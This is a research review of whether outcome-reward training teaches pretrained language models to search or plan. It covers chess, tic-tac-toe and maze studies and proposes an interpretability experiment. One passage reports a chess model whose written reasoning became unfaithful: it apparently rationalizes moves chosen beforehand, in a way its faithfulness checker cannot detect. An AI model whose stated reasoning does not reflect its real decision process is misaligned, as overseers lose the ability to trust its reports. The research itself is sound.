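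However, the model gradually loses alternative routes. Suppose it uses two correct routes equally often, and six of its next ten successes happen to use the left one. Training then makes the left route more likely, so the model will probably use it even more in the next batch, and the reward does not correct the imbalance. Wang and colleagues proved that diversity tends to fall even after the model reaches perfect training accuracy. In their experiments, the model eventually produced only one path for each pair, and accuracy on new pairs declined.

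A common remedy is to penalize the model for moving away from its original behavior. If $q_0(k)$ is the original probability of step $k$, $v(k)$ is the chance that the step belongs to a correct path, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty, the final probability of any step the model still uses is proportional to

$$q_0(k)\,e^{v(k)/\lambda}.$$

For example, suppose the only correct step starts with a probability of 1% and always leads to success, while the alternatives never do. The correct step's probability rises to only about 7% with a penalty weight of $\lambda = 0.5$, but to more than 99% with $\lambda = 0.1$. A strong penalty therefore preserves variety but can also preserve the model's existing errors.

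A network may still consider alternatives internally after they disappear from its output. The Sokoban network, for example, can represent two routes while choosing the one it follows. Wang and colleagues' theorems can't address this, because they assume that the model's next step depends only on the current point and the target. A table of good next steps would satisfy this assumption without any look-ahead.

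### How far the theorems are from a frontier model

All three sets of theorems rely on simplifications that do not hold for frontier models.

| Theorems | Model | Starting point | Task and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran-Milo and colleagues | One layer of simplified attention; training changes only the attention weights | It treats all points alike and already prefers forward steps to backward ones | Two chains; examples start either near the end or far from it; the model can write only points and can't repeat the previous one; training uses exact average gradients |
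| Yang and colleagues | Two attention heads with many weights fixed at zero | All trainable weights are zero, with no pretraining | Regular trees with perfectly reliable labels; training moves from one level to two and freezes part of the model; it uses exact average gradients |
| Wang and colleagues | The next step depends only on the current point and target | The model has learned from paths through the same graph | One fixed graph with a perfect check of every path |

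Ran-Milo and colleagues found similar behavior in experiments that relaxed most of their assumptions, and their results with Qwen suggest that the benefit of easy examples extends to pretrained models. The other two papers tested only small transformers on graphs or trees. Wang and colleagues included Blocksworld, a planning problem about stacking blocks, but represented it as a graph of possible arrangements.

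### Searches that a model can copy

A language model's pretraining data also includes examples of people working through problems, which the Sokoban network never had. Chess commentary compares possible moves, and a discussion of a software bug may record several failed fixes. A model that learns to predict such text can learn to write out a search before it receives any reward for solving problems.

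*How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues, 2025) studies how rewards can make rare worked solutions more common. The main task was parity, and the training examples either gave only the answer (short) or updated it after each bit (long). Transformers quickly learned to answer correctly in the long format but could only guess in the short one. When fewer than about a third of the examples were long, the models' most likely response was a short guess.

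Suppose 25% of a model's responses are long and always right, and the rest are short and right half the time. Long responses then make up 40% of its correct answers. If the model trains on those correct answers, 40% of its next responses will be long. Repeating the process raises that share to 57%, then 73%. The ratio of long to short responses doubles each round, so even if long responses started at 1%, they would be the majority after seven rounds.

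In experiments with 50 bits, models trained only on next-token prediction still performed close to chance after about ten million examples. Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 100% with relatively few additional examples, if pretraining had lasted long enough. Llama models trained on mixtures of short and long solutions to mathematics problems showed the same pattern.

Tsilivis and colleagues prove their theorem for a series of linear predictors rather than a transformer, with a reward that checks any written steps as well as the answer. The theorem also assumes that the pretraining data contain correct worked solutions. They consider this a natural way to view internet text, but they did not measure how common such solutions are. Parity also requires no search. Written examples of search may be rarer than worked solutions, because published solutions often leave out failed attempts.

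If the training text contains enough examples of people searching in writing, reinforcement learning could produce written search in a language model without inventing it. The model would use this human method more often because it earns rewards. Such a model could search well in text without developing anything like the Sokoban network's internal planner, which arose without any examples to copy.

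## Small pretrained language models trained with outcome rewards

Researchers disagree about whether outcome rewards can teach a pretrained language model a new ability. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) argues that rewards mostly reinforce the ways of reasoning a model already tended to use. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (Yuan et al., 2025) argues that rewards can also teach a model to combine old skills into new ones, such as applying two operations in a row after learning each separately.

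The Sokoban networks started from random weights, so they had no existing abilities for training to strengthen. If Yue and colleagues are right, a language model would have a planner after reward training only if pretraining had already produced one.

Much of the case for sharpening relies on pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Suppose a model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. With 64 attempts, it has a 96% chance of solving each one. If training then raises its success rate on the first problem to 90% and lowers it on the second to zero, average pass@1 rises from 5% to 45%, but average pass@64 falls from 96% to 50%. Yue and colleagues found that for large $k$, base models matched or beat the versions trained with rewards.

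Pass@k is less informative when there are few possible answers. A chess player who picks at random from 30 legal moves has an 89% chance of picking the best one at least once in 64 tries. If training made this player perfect, pass@1 would rise from 3% to 100%, but pass@64 would rise only from 89% to 100%. Pass@k at large k can therefore stay nearly flat during training even when the way a model chooses its moves changes a lot.

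Sharpening could also be enough to make a model search in writing if it already does so occasionally. In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) gave two three-billion-parameter models, one Qwen and one Llama, the same reward training on the number game Countdown. Qwen improved far more. Before this training, it already checked its work and backtracked from failed attempts, which Llama rarely did. Llama caught up when they fine-tuned it on examples of these habits before the reward training. Examples that used the habits but reached wrong answers worked about as well as correct ones. At least in this game, reward training seems to have worked well only when the model already did some search in writing.

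### Choosing the steps or carrying them out

In *Decomposing Elements of Problem Solving*, Qin, Park and colleagues (2025) studied which part of mathematical problem solving improves with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on school mathematics, using the GRPO algorithm. They then drew 64 solutions to each test problem at several temperatures, which control how random a model's choices are.

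Before training, the 1.5-billion-parameter model did much worse on easy problems at high temperatures than at low ones. After training, temperature made little difference. Most of the improvement came on problems the model had already solved some of the time. Only two of the training problems examined became solvable, and none of the test problems did.

To separate planning from execution, Qin and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini list the essential steps of each reference solution, then judge whether an attempt contained those steps and carried them out correctly. Even the smallest model's attempts usually contained the right steps. GRPO mainly improved execution by reducing elementary arithmetic and logic errors. Mistakes about high-school mathematics remained roughly as common.

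This is fairly good evidence about school mathematics but weak evidence about search. Most of the problems have one standard approach with three or four steps, which a model can recall from similar problems. Planning was already easy for these models, so training with rewards could improve it only a little.

Qin and colleagues also built an artificial version of the task, in which a small transformer had to infer a sequence of actions from a question and apply them using a table it had memorized. Training with rewards again mostly improved reliability. But the model solved noticeably more new problems when they removed misleading cues from the data, reduced the number of possible actions or used four times as much data for the reward training. The limit they found in real mathematics may therefore depend partly on the data.

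Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, reached a more favorable conclusion about planning. Their reward training raised the average score of Qwen-2.5-Math-7B on five mathematics benchmarks from 35% to 65%. When they added a step-by-step plan to each problem, the base model did worse on the hardest benchmarks, while the trained model's score fell much less. They suggest that rewards may help models "formulate and follow internal strategies." The trained model may instead have just become harder to distract. "Internal" here means that the strategy did not come from the prompt, and does not imply that researchers found it in the activations.

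A second round of training used problems that the model had failed 20 times in a row. Its average score fell slightly, to 64%, when it trained on these problems alone, and rose to 67% when the researchers added parts of the solutions to the prompts. This fits the theorems on outcome rewards, in which a model needs problems it can solve before it can learn from harder ones.

### Chess models taken through every stage of training

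Among studies of tasks that reward looking ahead, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches a frontier model's training. Its chess models went through pretraining, imitation of written reasoning and outcome rewards. They use a standard language-model architecture, but their vocabulary has only 81 tokens, all for writing chess moves.

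In pretraining, ten models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters learned to predict the next move in human games. Their input was only the moves so far, so they had to infer the board position.

Next, the models learned to search in writing. For each puzzle, a pretrained model with 200 million parameters proposed eight first moves and about eight continuations of each, typically around five moves long. Shen and colleagues merged continuations that began with the same moves into a tree and wrote it out one branch at a time. A chess engine picked the best line. The models then trained on the tree followed by that line, so they learned to list alternatives and then choose one.

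In the last stage, the models attempted new puzzles and received a reward of 1 if every move was right and 0 otherwise. The main reward experiments covered 36 combinations of model size and amount of pretraining, using four sizes from 20 million to 680 million parameters.

Shen and colleagues found that they could predict the share of puzzles a model solved after reward training with

$$R = f(L) + g(N,T)\,\big(\log_{10} C - \log_{10} C_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

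Here $L$ is the model's prediction error after pretraining, $N$ is its number of parameters, $T$ is the number of pretraining tokens, and $C$ is the computation used for reward training. $C_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference amount. The first term sets the level, which is higher for models that predict human games better. The second term adds the same amount, $g$, for each tenfold increase in reward computation, and $g$ grows mainly with the number of pretraining tokens.

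Shen and colleagues tested the formula by predicting each run from all the others, with a typical error of about two percentage points. The error rose to about five percentage points when they predicted all the 680-million-parameter models from smaller ones. The formula predicts the level of performance better than the shape of individual learning curves, and it applies only before a model's score levels off.

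The researchers repeated this part of the study on ordinary text. They gave the same reward training to versions of a one-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model saved after 10 billion to 200 billion tokens of pretraining, mostly on mathematical text. Versions with more pretraining again scored higher after reward training and improved faster. This is evidence that the scaling relation found in chess also holds in mathematics. The researchers did not examine how the mathematics model's reasoning changed, so the findings about search come only from chess.

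### Correct moves that had been nearly absent

Shen and colleagues also used chess to test the sharpening claim move by move. If rewards sharpened a model uniformly, the new probability of each move would be proportional to its old probability raised to a power $\alpha > 1$. With $\alpha = 2$, for example, three moves with probabilities of 60%, 36% and 4% would change to about 73%, 26% and 0.3%. Uniform sharpening therefore makes rare moves rarer, even when they are correct.

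In a 50-million-parameter model, the best-fitting power after 750 steps of reward training was 1.35, but raising the old probabilities to that power removed only 17% of the difference between the model before and after reward training. The change also varied with puzzle difficulty. On easy puzzles, rewards mostly strengthened correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, rewards more often lifted a correct move into the top three from a probability below 5%, but also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first.

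In one hard puzzle, the pretrained model put about 95% of its probability on a wrong move and almost none on the right one. After imitation training, it spread its probability over many moves, but the right one still had a low probability. Training with rewards then made the right move the most likely, though a wrong move also kept a substantial share.

Training can find such moves by chance. With eight attempts per puzzle, a move with a 4% probability would turn up at least once 28% of the time. But the test positions did not appear in training, so the model must have learned something that helps it identify good moves in new positions. It may have learned a better way to compare lines, or it may just recognize tactical patterns better.

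In the larger models, pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat and sometimes fell slightly. This was partly because the reinforced wrong moves cancelled some of the benefit of the newly found right ones. Rewards therefore did more than sharpen these models uniformly, but they did not consistently increase the range of puzzles the models could solve in several attempts.

### How the written search changed

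Each attempt contains a written tree, so Shen and colleagues could measure the search directly. In the two models they examined most closely, the trees became wider during reward training but no deeper. The models proposed better moves for both players, mentioned the right move more often and became more likely to choose the best of the moves they considered. Even after 1,000 training steps, few of the 50-million-parameter model's attempts contained the first four steps of the correct line. Reward training improved the choice of first move more than the ability to follow a line to its end.

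One experiment suggests that the models use what they write. Before reward training, Shen and colleagues replaced the opponent replies a model had predicted in its written trees with those from the puzzle's solution. The model then solved more puzzles, so the text clearly affected its moves. This does not establish that the model compares its written lines, because the correct replies also give away part of the solution.

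This written procedure counts as learned search, but the models learned the format by imitation, and a chess engine had supplied the correct selections. Every reward experiment started from a model that had already learned to write these trees, so the study cannot show whether rewards alone would have led the models to search. Rewards did lead the models to return to earlier lines more often than they would have under the strict branch-by-branch order they had copied.

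### General-purpose models learning chess

Models pretrained on ordinary text start with much less knowledge of chess. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) used rewards to train two Qwen2.5 models (3 and 7 billion parameters) and a Llama model (8 billion) on 19,200 puzzle positions. The prompt listed the legal moves. In one version, only the correct move earned a reward. In another, the reward was the chance of winning after the chosen move, as estimated by the chess network of Ruoss and colleagues.

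Rewarding only the right move failed completely for two of the three models. The graded reward generally worked better, but accuracy leveled off at 25% to 30%. Fine-tuning the two larger models on 1,000 examples of reasoning by OpenAI's o3 made their explanations more thorough but did not raise this limit.

Hwang and colleagues attribute the plateau to poor knowledge of chess. They gave the original models a position and up to five moves and asked for the resulting position. None ever got it completely right. When choosing the better of two moves, the versions trained to follow instructions were right only 52% to 54% of the time. This may be why copying o3's reasoning did not help, since a procedure for comparing where moves lead is of little use to a model that can't work out the position after a move.

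The Sokoban networks also began without knowing how moves change the board, and they learned this from rewards. But they trained for a billion steps or more, while Hwang and colleagues used a small set of positions. The plateau that Hwang and colleagues saw suggests that brief reward training can't make up for poor preparation. It is weaker evidence that rewards can never teach a language model to look ahead.

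Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) provided that preparation in *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on chess data before rewarding it for tasks such as finding the best move. They trained one version to name the best move immediately, and another to write a line of four to six moves, counting both players' moves, and estimate how the line would change the balance of the game. After reward training, the two versions performed about equally well. The best model, which had trained on both kinds of data, beat OpenAI's much larger gpt-oss-120b on several of the chess tasks, though it played badly against o3 in full games.

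When the model had learned to name moves immediately before reward training, the rewards improved its moves but also made its reasoning unfaithful, meaning the move it played often did not follow from what it had written. If it had instead learned to write lines of play, its moves mostly remained consistent with its reasoning.

Dionisopoulos and colleagues suggest that the unfaithful model may be rationalizing a move it has "already decided" on. Its moves improved without its responses getting longer, which fits this explanation. If it is right, the rewards strengthened a skill in the activations while the text became partly irrelevant to the choice of move. That skill could be look-ahead like Leela's, or recognition of familiar patterns. Another language model judged faithfulness by checking whether the text agreed with the move. This check can't detect a model that chooses its move first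 and then writes a consistent argument for it.

Imitating search did not always help either. One data set described a tree search in English, including the branches that the search rejected. A model trained on it did worse than one trained on ordinary reasoning written by another language model. Most of the data set's text was stock phrases. After brief training, a small model could predict 71% of its tokens almost with certainty, compared with 24% for the lines of play. Shen and colleagues' trees, by contrast, contained almost nothing but moves. Dionisopoulos and colleagues also found no clear trend in how rewards changed their stronger models' use of reasoning strategies. The finding that backtracking mattered so much in Countdown may therefore not apply to games that require more specialized knowledge.

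### Inside models trained on tic-tac-toe

In *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, Nagar and Tan (2026) examined models' activations before, during and after reward training. They used GRPO to teach tic-tac-toe to Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters and a Llama model with 1 billion parameters. A program found the best move in every position by exhaustive search, and the models earned rewards for correct and legal moves in the required format.

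The larger Qwen model's share of best moves rose from 8% to 76%. It did almost as well on positions it had not trained on, so it had not just memorized the answers. It drew all 16 full games against one of the lighter commercial models. But when the prompt showed the board as a text diagram instead of describing it in words, its accuracy fell to 50%.

Nagar and Tan examined what had changed inside the model using sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. They reduced the feature activations to two dimensions and looked at which positions grouped together. Before reward training, the groups in a middle layer mainly reflected whose turn it was. Afterward, they reflected how far the game had progressed. Positions where the player needed to win or block never formed clear groups.

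The autoencoders were trained on general web text, so they may have lacked features specific to tic-tac-toe. A two-dimensional picture can also hide structure. Nagar and Tan therefore trained probes on the raw activations as well. A probe score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

| What the probe predicted | Before reward training | After reward training |
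|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Stage of the game | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Pieces forming a row, column or diagonal pattern | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Strategic situation, such as a guaranteed win or a required block | 0.69 | 0.68 |

A more flexible probe for the strategic situation scored 0.75 before training and 0.73 after. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model learned to make better use of what the prompt states rather than to form strategic concepts.

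The probes support a narrower conclusion because they read only the last token of the prompt, before the model wrote any reasoning. A model that works out threats as it writes need not represent them beforehand. In one example, the trained model wrote that if it played a certain square, its opponent would have to block, and then it chose the best move. It also described the board incorrectly, so this text may not explain the choice. But since the model found the best move about three-quarters of the time, it must have had the information it needed by the time it answered. The probes could have missed that information because it appeared later or didn't match the researchers' categories.

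Nagar and Tan also tested which activations affect the move. They made 100 pairs of positions that differed in the location of one piece and had different best moves. They copied activations from one position to the other at the point where the model gives its answer. In layer 25 of 28, this made the model play the other position's best move in 66 cases, compared with 10 without the edit and 12 when the activations came from an unrelated position. The same edit in layers 13, 17 and 21 had no effect. Layer 25 is close to the output, so the edit may have transferred a finished decision. The experiment does not show how the model reached that decision or whether it considered other moves.

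Tic-tac-toe is also a poor game for testing whether models learn to search. It has only 5,478 legal positions, and Hubinger and colleagues used it as their example of a game that doesn't need search. Even someone who expects frontier models to search would have little reason to expect search in this game.

### Behavior without mechanisms

Of these experiments, only Nagar and Tan's looked at activations. The others measured answers, move probabilities or written reasoning. Together, the experiments provide good evidence that rewards can make a small model's written search more effective, especially after suitable pretraining and imitation, but little evidence about planning in the model's activations.

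None of these studies looked for several candidate moves inside a pretrained model, or for a signal that favors one over another, and then edited that signal to see whether the model changed its choice. Evidence of that kind made the Sokoban case convincing. Xu and colleagues probed a GRPO-trained model while it was reasoning in writing, but they looked for its answer and upcoming text, not for options it rejected.

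No one removed the unfaithful chess model's written reasoning to see how well it still played, or looked for lines of play that Shen and colleagues' models considered but did not write down. It is also unknown whether outcome rewards would lead a pretrained model to develop search on a task that needs it if the model's training data contained no examples of search to imitate.

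## How to design an intermediate experiment that separates the views

The missing experiment would train a pretrained language model with outcome rewards on a task that needs search, then check whether its activations represent the options it rejected. Researchers have proposed several parts of this experiment.

### What researchers have proposed

In *Concrete experiments in inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger suggested having a language model act in an environment to earn a reward. Researchers would infer from its behavior which objective it seemed to pursue, measure how coherent that objective was, and compare it with the objective of an agent trained directly on the reward. He also suggested a simpler test, in which the model plays a new game whose rules are explained in the prompt. The model could not rely on remembered moves, but it could still use general rules of thumb, so good play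 alone would not show that it searches.

Later proposals mostly concern what to vary. Bush and colleagues want to know how architecture and environment dynamics affect whether planning emerges. Hanna and Ameisen, who studied only Qwen-3, call for comparisons between model families. They lacked transcoders for similarly capable models from other families, but note that researchers could use probes instead if they trained new ones for every task. Ran-Milo and colleagues hope to see their theory extended to the kind of reinforcement learning developers use. Wang and colleagues suggest Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step and could preserve alternative routes that other methods lose. In their analysis, outcome rewards alone bias these estimates, and rewards for intermediate steps remove the bias.

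Trott asks what would count as a representative sample of language models, and begins with models that differ as little as possible. Such models are hard to produce at the frontier. Shen and colleagues explain that repeating both pretraining and reward training many times would cost too much, and that the pretraining text is so large and varied that researchers can't easily tell which stage produced a given behavior.

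### A puzzle with three routes

The following illustrative design combines elements of these proposals, and no one has run it. Each puzzle describes rooms connected by one-way doors, in sentences such as "The door from Tavo to Brin costs 3." The model must write out the cheapest route from Tavo to the exit. It can't go back through a door, so a wrong first move can't be undone, like a bad push in Sokoban.

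| First room after Tavo | Tolls along the route | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Brin | 3, 1, 1 | 5 |
| Kesh | 2, 3, 2 | 7 |
| Oska | 1, 6, 2 | 9 |

A model that takes the cheapest first door would choose Oska, the worst route. Tracing a path back from the exit doesn't identify the best route either, because all three routes lead there. The model has to add up the tolls and compare the totals. Researchers know in advance the right answer and the two routes the model should reject, so the task keeps the main advantage that tilmanr and colleagues saw in mazes.

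To test for search, researchers would first find where the model represents each route's total. They would then edit the activations so that Brin's total appears to be above 7. A model that compares totals should switch to Kesh, the second-cheapest route. If the edit merely disrupts the model, it should end up with Kesh and Oska about equally often. If $p_2$ is the share of edits that produce the second-cheapest route and $p_3$ the share that produce the most expensive one, a simple search score is

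$$S = p_2 - p_3.$$

With 60% of edits leading to the second-cheapest route and 10% to the most expensive, the score would be 50 points.

### Seven kinds of model

The main model is pretrained on ordinary text, learns the puzzles from outcome rewards, has a fixed depth and must answer without written reasoning. Four other models each differ from it in one respect: one has no pretraining, one is looped, one learns by imitating correct routes instead of from rewards, and one may write out its reasoning before answering. Two more models, one looped and one trained by imitation, repeat those comparisons without pretraining. The looped model without pretraining is the most similar to the Sokoban network, so if it shows no search, the puzzle or the tools are probably at fault.

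All seven models would first learn to imitate answers to puzzles in which every door leads straight to the exit. Without this practice, the models that start from random weights would almost never earn a reward. Shen and colleagues give this problem as the reason language models need a pretrained starting point. The main training would then mix puzzles with routes of one to five doors, because outcome rewards can fail when every problem is hard.

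The table gives the search score expected under each view. These predictions are inferences from the arguments for each view, and the views' supporters might revise them.

| Model | The findings carry over | They do not | Only some conclusions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pretraining | High | High | High |
| No pretraining, looped | High | High | High |
| No pretraining, imitation | Lower than with rewards | No clear prediction | No clear prediction, but it sets the direction to look for after pretraining |
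| Pretrained (the main model) | High, with a similar procedure | Near zero | Above zero in some runs, probably with a different procedure |
| Pretrained, looped | High | Near zero, unless fixed depth was the main obstacle | Looping shifts the score in the same direction as it did without pretraining |
| Pretrained, imitation | Lower than with rewards | Near zero | Imitation shifts the score in the same direction as it did without pretraining |
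| Pretrained, may write | High in the activations as well as in the text | Near zero in the activations, with any search in the text | Depends on the puzzle, with more of the search in the text on long routes |

The main model is the most useful for separating the first two views. If it scores high, researchers can separate the first view from the third by working out the looped network's procedure and using that procedure to predict which edits will change the pretrained model's choice. Successful predictions would mean that the algorithm itself had carried over.

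### What 63 runs can detect

Following Trott, the experiment would use nine seeds for each kind of model, for a total of 63 runs. Repeating the reward training nine times from one pretrained model would take less compute, but every result would then depend on that model's peculiarities. The Pythia models already come with nine seeds at each of four sizes, so only the looped versions would need new pretraining. At the largest size, 410 million parameters, pretraining nine looped models that run their layers twice would take about $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations in total, with each model processing Pythia's 300 billion tokens. This would take roughly 9,000 hours on a GPU that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second.

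Suppose the search score varies between seeds with a standard deviation $s$ of 15 points. With $n$ seeds of each kind, the smallest difference between two kinds of model that the experiment would detect 80% of the time, at the usual 5% significance level, is about

$$\Delta = 2.8\,s\sqrt{2/n}.$$

With nine seeds, the smallest difference the experiment could detect is 20 points. It could distinguish a score of 50 from a score near zero, but detecting a difference of 5 points would take about 140 seeds of each kind. Showing that looping matters more with pretraining than without it would require the two effects to differ by at least 28 points. Testing each model on more puzzles would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from differences between seeds. Comparisons among the main, imitation and writing models can be somewhat more precise, since all three can start from the same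 nine pretrained models.

If none of the nine main models searched, that would also not rule out search in other models like them, because as many as 28% of them could still search.

### Controls

The researchers should run the whole analysis on each pretrained model before its reward training. If the score is already high, pretraining built the search procedure and reward training at most strengthened it. Comparing the results before and after reward training bears directly on the dispute over whether such training creates abilities or only strengthens existing ones.

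Probe results should be compared with those from an untrained network of the same design and from the puzzle text alone. The edits matter more than the probes, and each edit needs a control edit of the same size in a random direction. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that published explanations of language models often hold only for the prompt studied, whereas an analysis of the weights applies to every input. The edits should therefore also work on puzzles with new names, layouts and wording.

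To stop the model from answering from memory, a program would invent the room names and keep every test layout out of the training data. Shen and colleagues took a similar precaution in chess, where no board position appeared in more than one of their three data sets. The researchers should also ask the model for the total toll of a single route. If it can't work this out, it has failed at addition, which is little evidence of whether it can search.

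The models allowed to write out their reasoning need one more test, because that reasoning may not match the route they choose. A chess model trained by Dionisopoulos and colleagues had a similar mismatch. Researchers could swap two totals in the model's text to see whether its route changes, then delete the text to see how well it still chooses a route.

This is a lot of analysis for 63 networks. Hanna and Ameisen's experiments took only about a day on one high-end GPU, but they already had transcoders for their models. AI agents could do some of the work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of six agents, without web access, a trained Sokoban network and the question Bush and colleagues had studied. On average, the agents recovered 76% of the original findings. Some may have known the paper from their training data, but other systems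 built on the same models recovered less than 20%, so recall probably doesn't explain the result. The agents were better at finding suitable probes than at using them to change the network's behavior, and they missed that the network plans from both ends, so for now people would still have to design the decisive edits.

### How the results could mislead

A high score for the main model would show that rewards can produce search in a pretrained model. But these models would have practiced the puzzle thousands of times, so the result would not show that language models search when they write emails or fix software. To test whether search extends beyond the practiced puzzle, researchers could use Hubinger's idea of an unfamiliar game. They could describe a scheduling problem with the same structure as the puzzle, give the model no training on it, and test whether edits to the same components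 change its schedule.

The edit might also change the model's choice for a reason other than the one being tested. If it changes how the model reads a single toll, this is much like changing the prompt, so the new choice shows only that the model can solve the altered puzzle. Asking the edited model what each door costs would reveal this. Separate scores for each route could also feed into a single output without being compared directly, as in Leela.

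Researchers could get a low score because they looked for the wrong thing. For example, a model might store only which of two routes is cheaper, without ever representing the total tolls. In Du and Chung's study, the weaker systems chose unsuitable probe targets early on, which held back everything they tried afterward. Researchers can reduce this risk by checking that their methods find search in the looped model without pretraining, although a pretrained model could still store the information differently.

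The models may also be too small. Only one Qwen-3 model reliably chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests, and it is 34 times the size of the largest Pythia model in this design. If one kind of model solves 90% of the puzzles and another 40%, the second may score low simply because it hasn't learned the task, so it would be fairer to compare saved copies with the same accuracy.

### Access to frontier models

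Anyone with enough hardware can record and edit the activations of an open-weight model, even one as large as Kimi K3. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata proposes as a working hypothesis that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters. Knowing what individual neurons respond to would help researchers find where the model represents the tolls and routes, but it would not show that the model compares them.

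Access to the strongest closed models depends on their developers. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to its internal risk assessment teams' access. Their stated job is to verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor key metrics, so it is unclear whether they could run an experiment like this one. Developers may also bring in outside expertise. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* (2026) describes talks between OpenAI and Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership.

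Even researchers with access to a frontier model are unlikely to be able to trace its planning weight by weight, as Taufeeque and colleagues did for much of the Sokoban network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, and that Anthropic's team now favors safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team announced a similar change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). According to Lindsey, tools that translate activations into text are proving tractable, and Anthropic already bases some of its production monitors on them, but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary defense.

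Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced the natural language autoencoder in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, a second tries to reconstruct the activation from the description, and the two train together to make the reconstruction accurate. This training doesn't directly reward faithful descriptions, but they became more informative as it went on. Another tool, the J++ lens, reads out concepts that a model represents in its middle layers. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that it finds intermediate steps in a model's reasoning more reliably than earlier versions did, though this result is preliminary.

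The toll puzzle could test both tools. Researchers would take a model that compares routes, as shown by edits, and check whether each tool reports Kesh as an option when the model writes "Brin". They would also test each tool on a model that relies on a simple rule, to see whether the tool reports a comparison that never happened. A model with 410 million parameters would probably write poor descriptions, so this test needs a larger one. Both tools are available for some open models, and the J++ lens is available for Qwen3.6-27B.

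The models that must answer without writing out their reasoning may also become more relevant to frontier models. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way.

### When a trend would justify extrapolating

The four Pythia sizes cover a 29-fold range, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Kimi K3 is about 6,800 times larger than the largest of them, so even a smooth trend across Pythia would be a weak basis for predicting its behavior. Adding Qwen-3 models up to 14 billion parameters would extend the range to 1,000-fold, but Kimi K3 would still be about 200 times larger than the largest model tested. The Qwen-3 models also have only one pretraining seed per size, so a change in results between sizes could reflect one unusual model.

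Comparing models by size alone isn't enough either. In the rhyming experiments, edits at the line break worked in Gemma-3-27B but rarely in a much larger Llama model. To be useful, a trend across sizes would have to appear in at least two model families after accounting for how much reward training each model received. The same kind of edit would also have to work at every size, since two models can get equal scores using different procedures.

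The most convincing evidence would be a successful forecast. Researchers would fit the trend to the smaller models, publish the search score they expect for a much larger open-weight model, and then measure it. Shen and colleagues did something similar in chess, though with larger errors for their largest models. If forecasts succeeded up to the size of Kimi K3, predicting the score of a closed frontier model would require much less extrapolation. A developer could then run the published puzzles and edits on its own model and report the score without releasing the weights.
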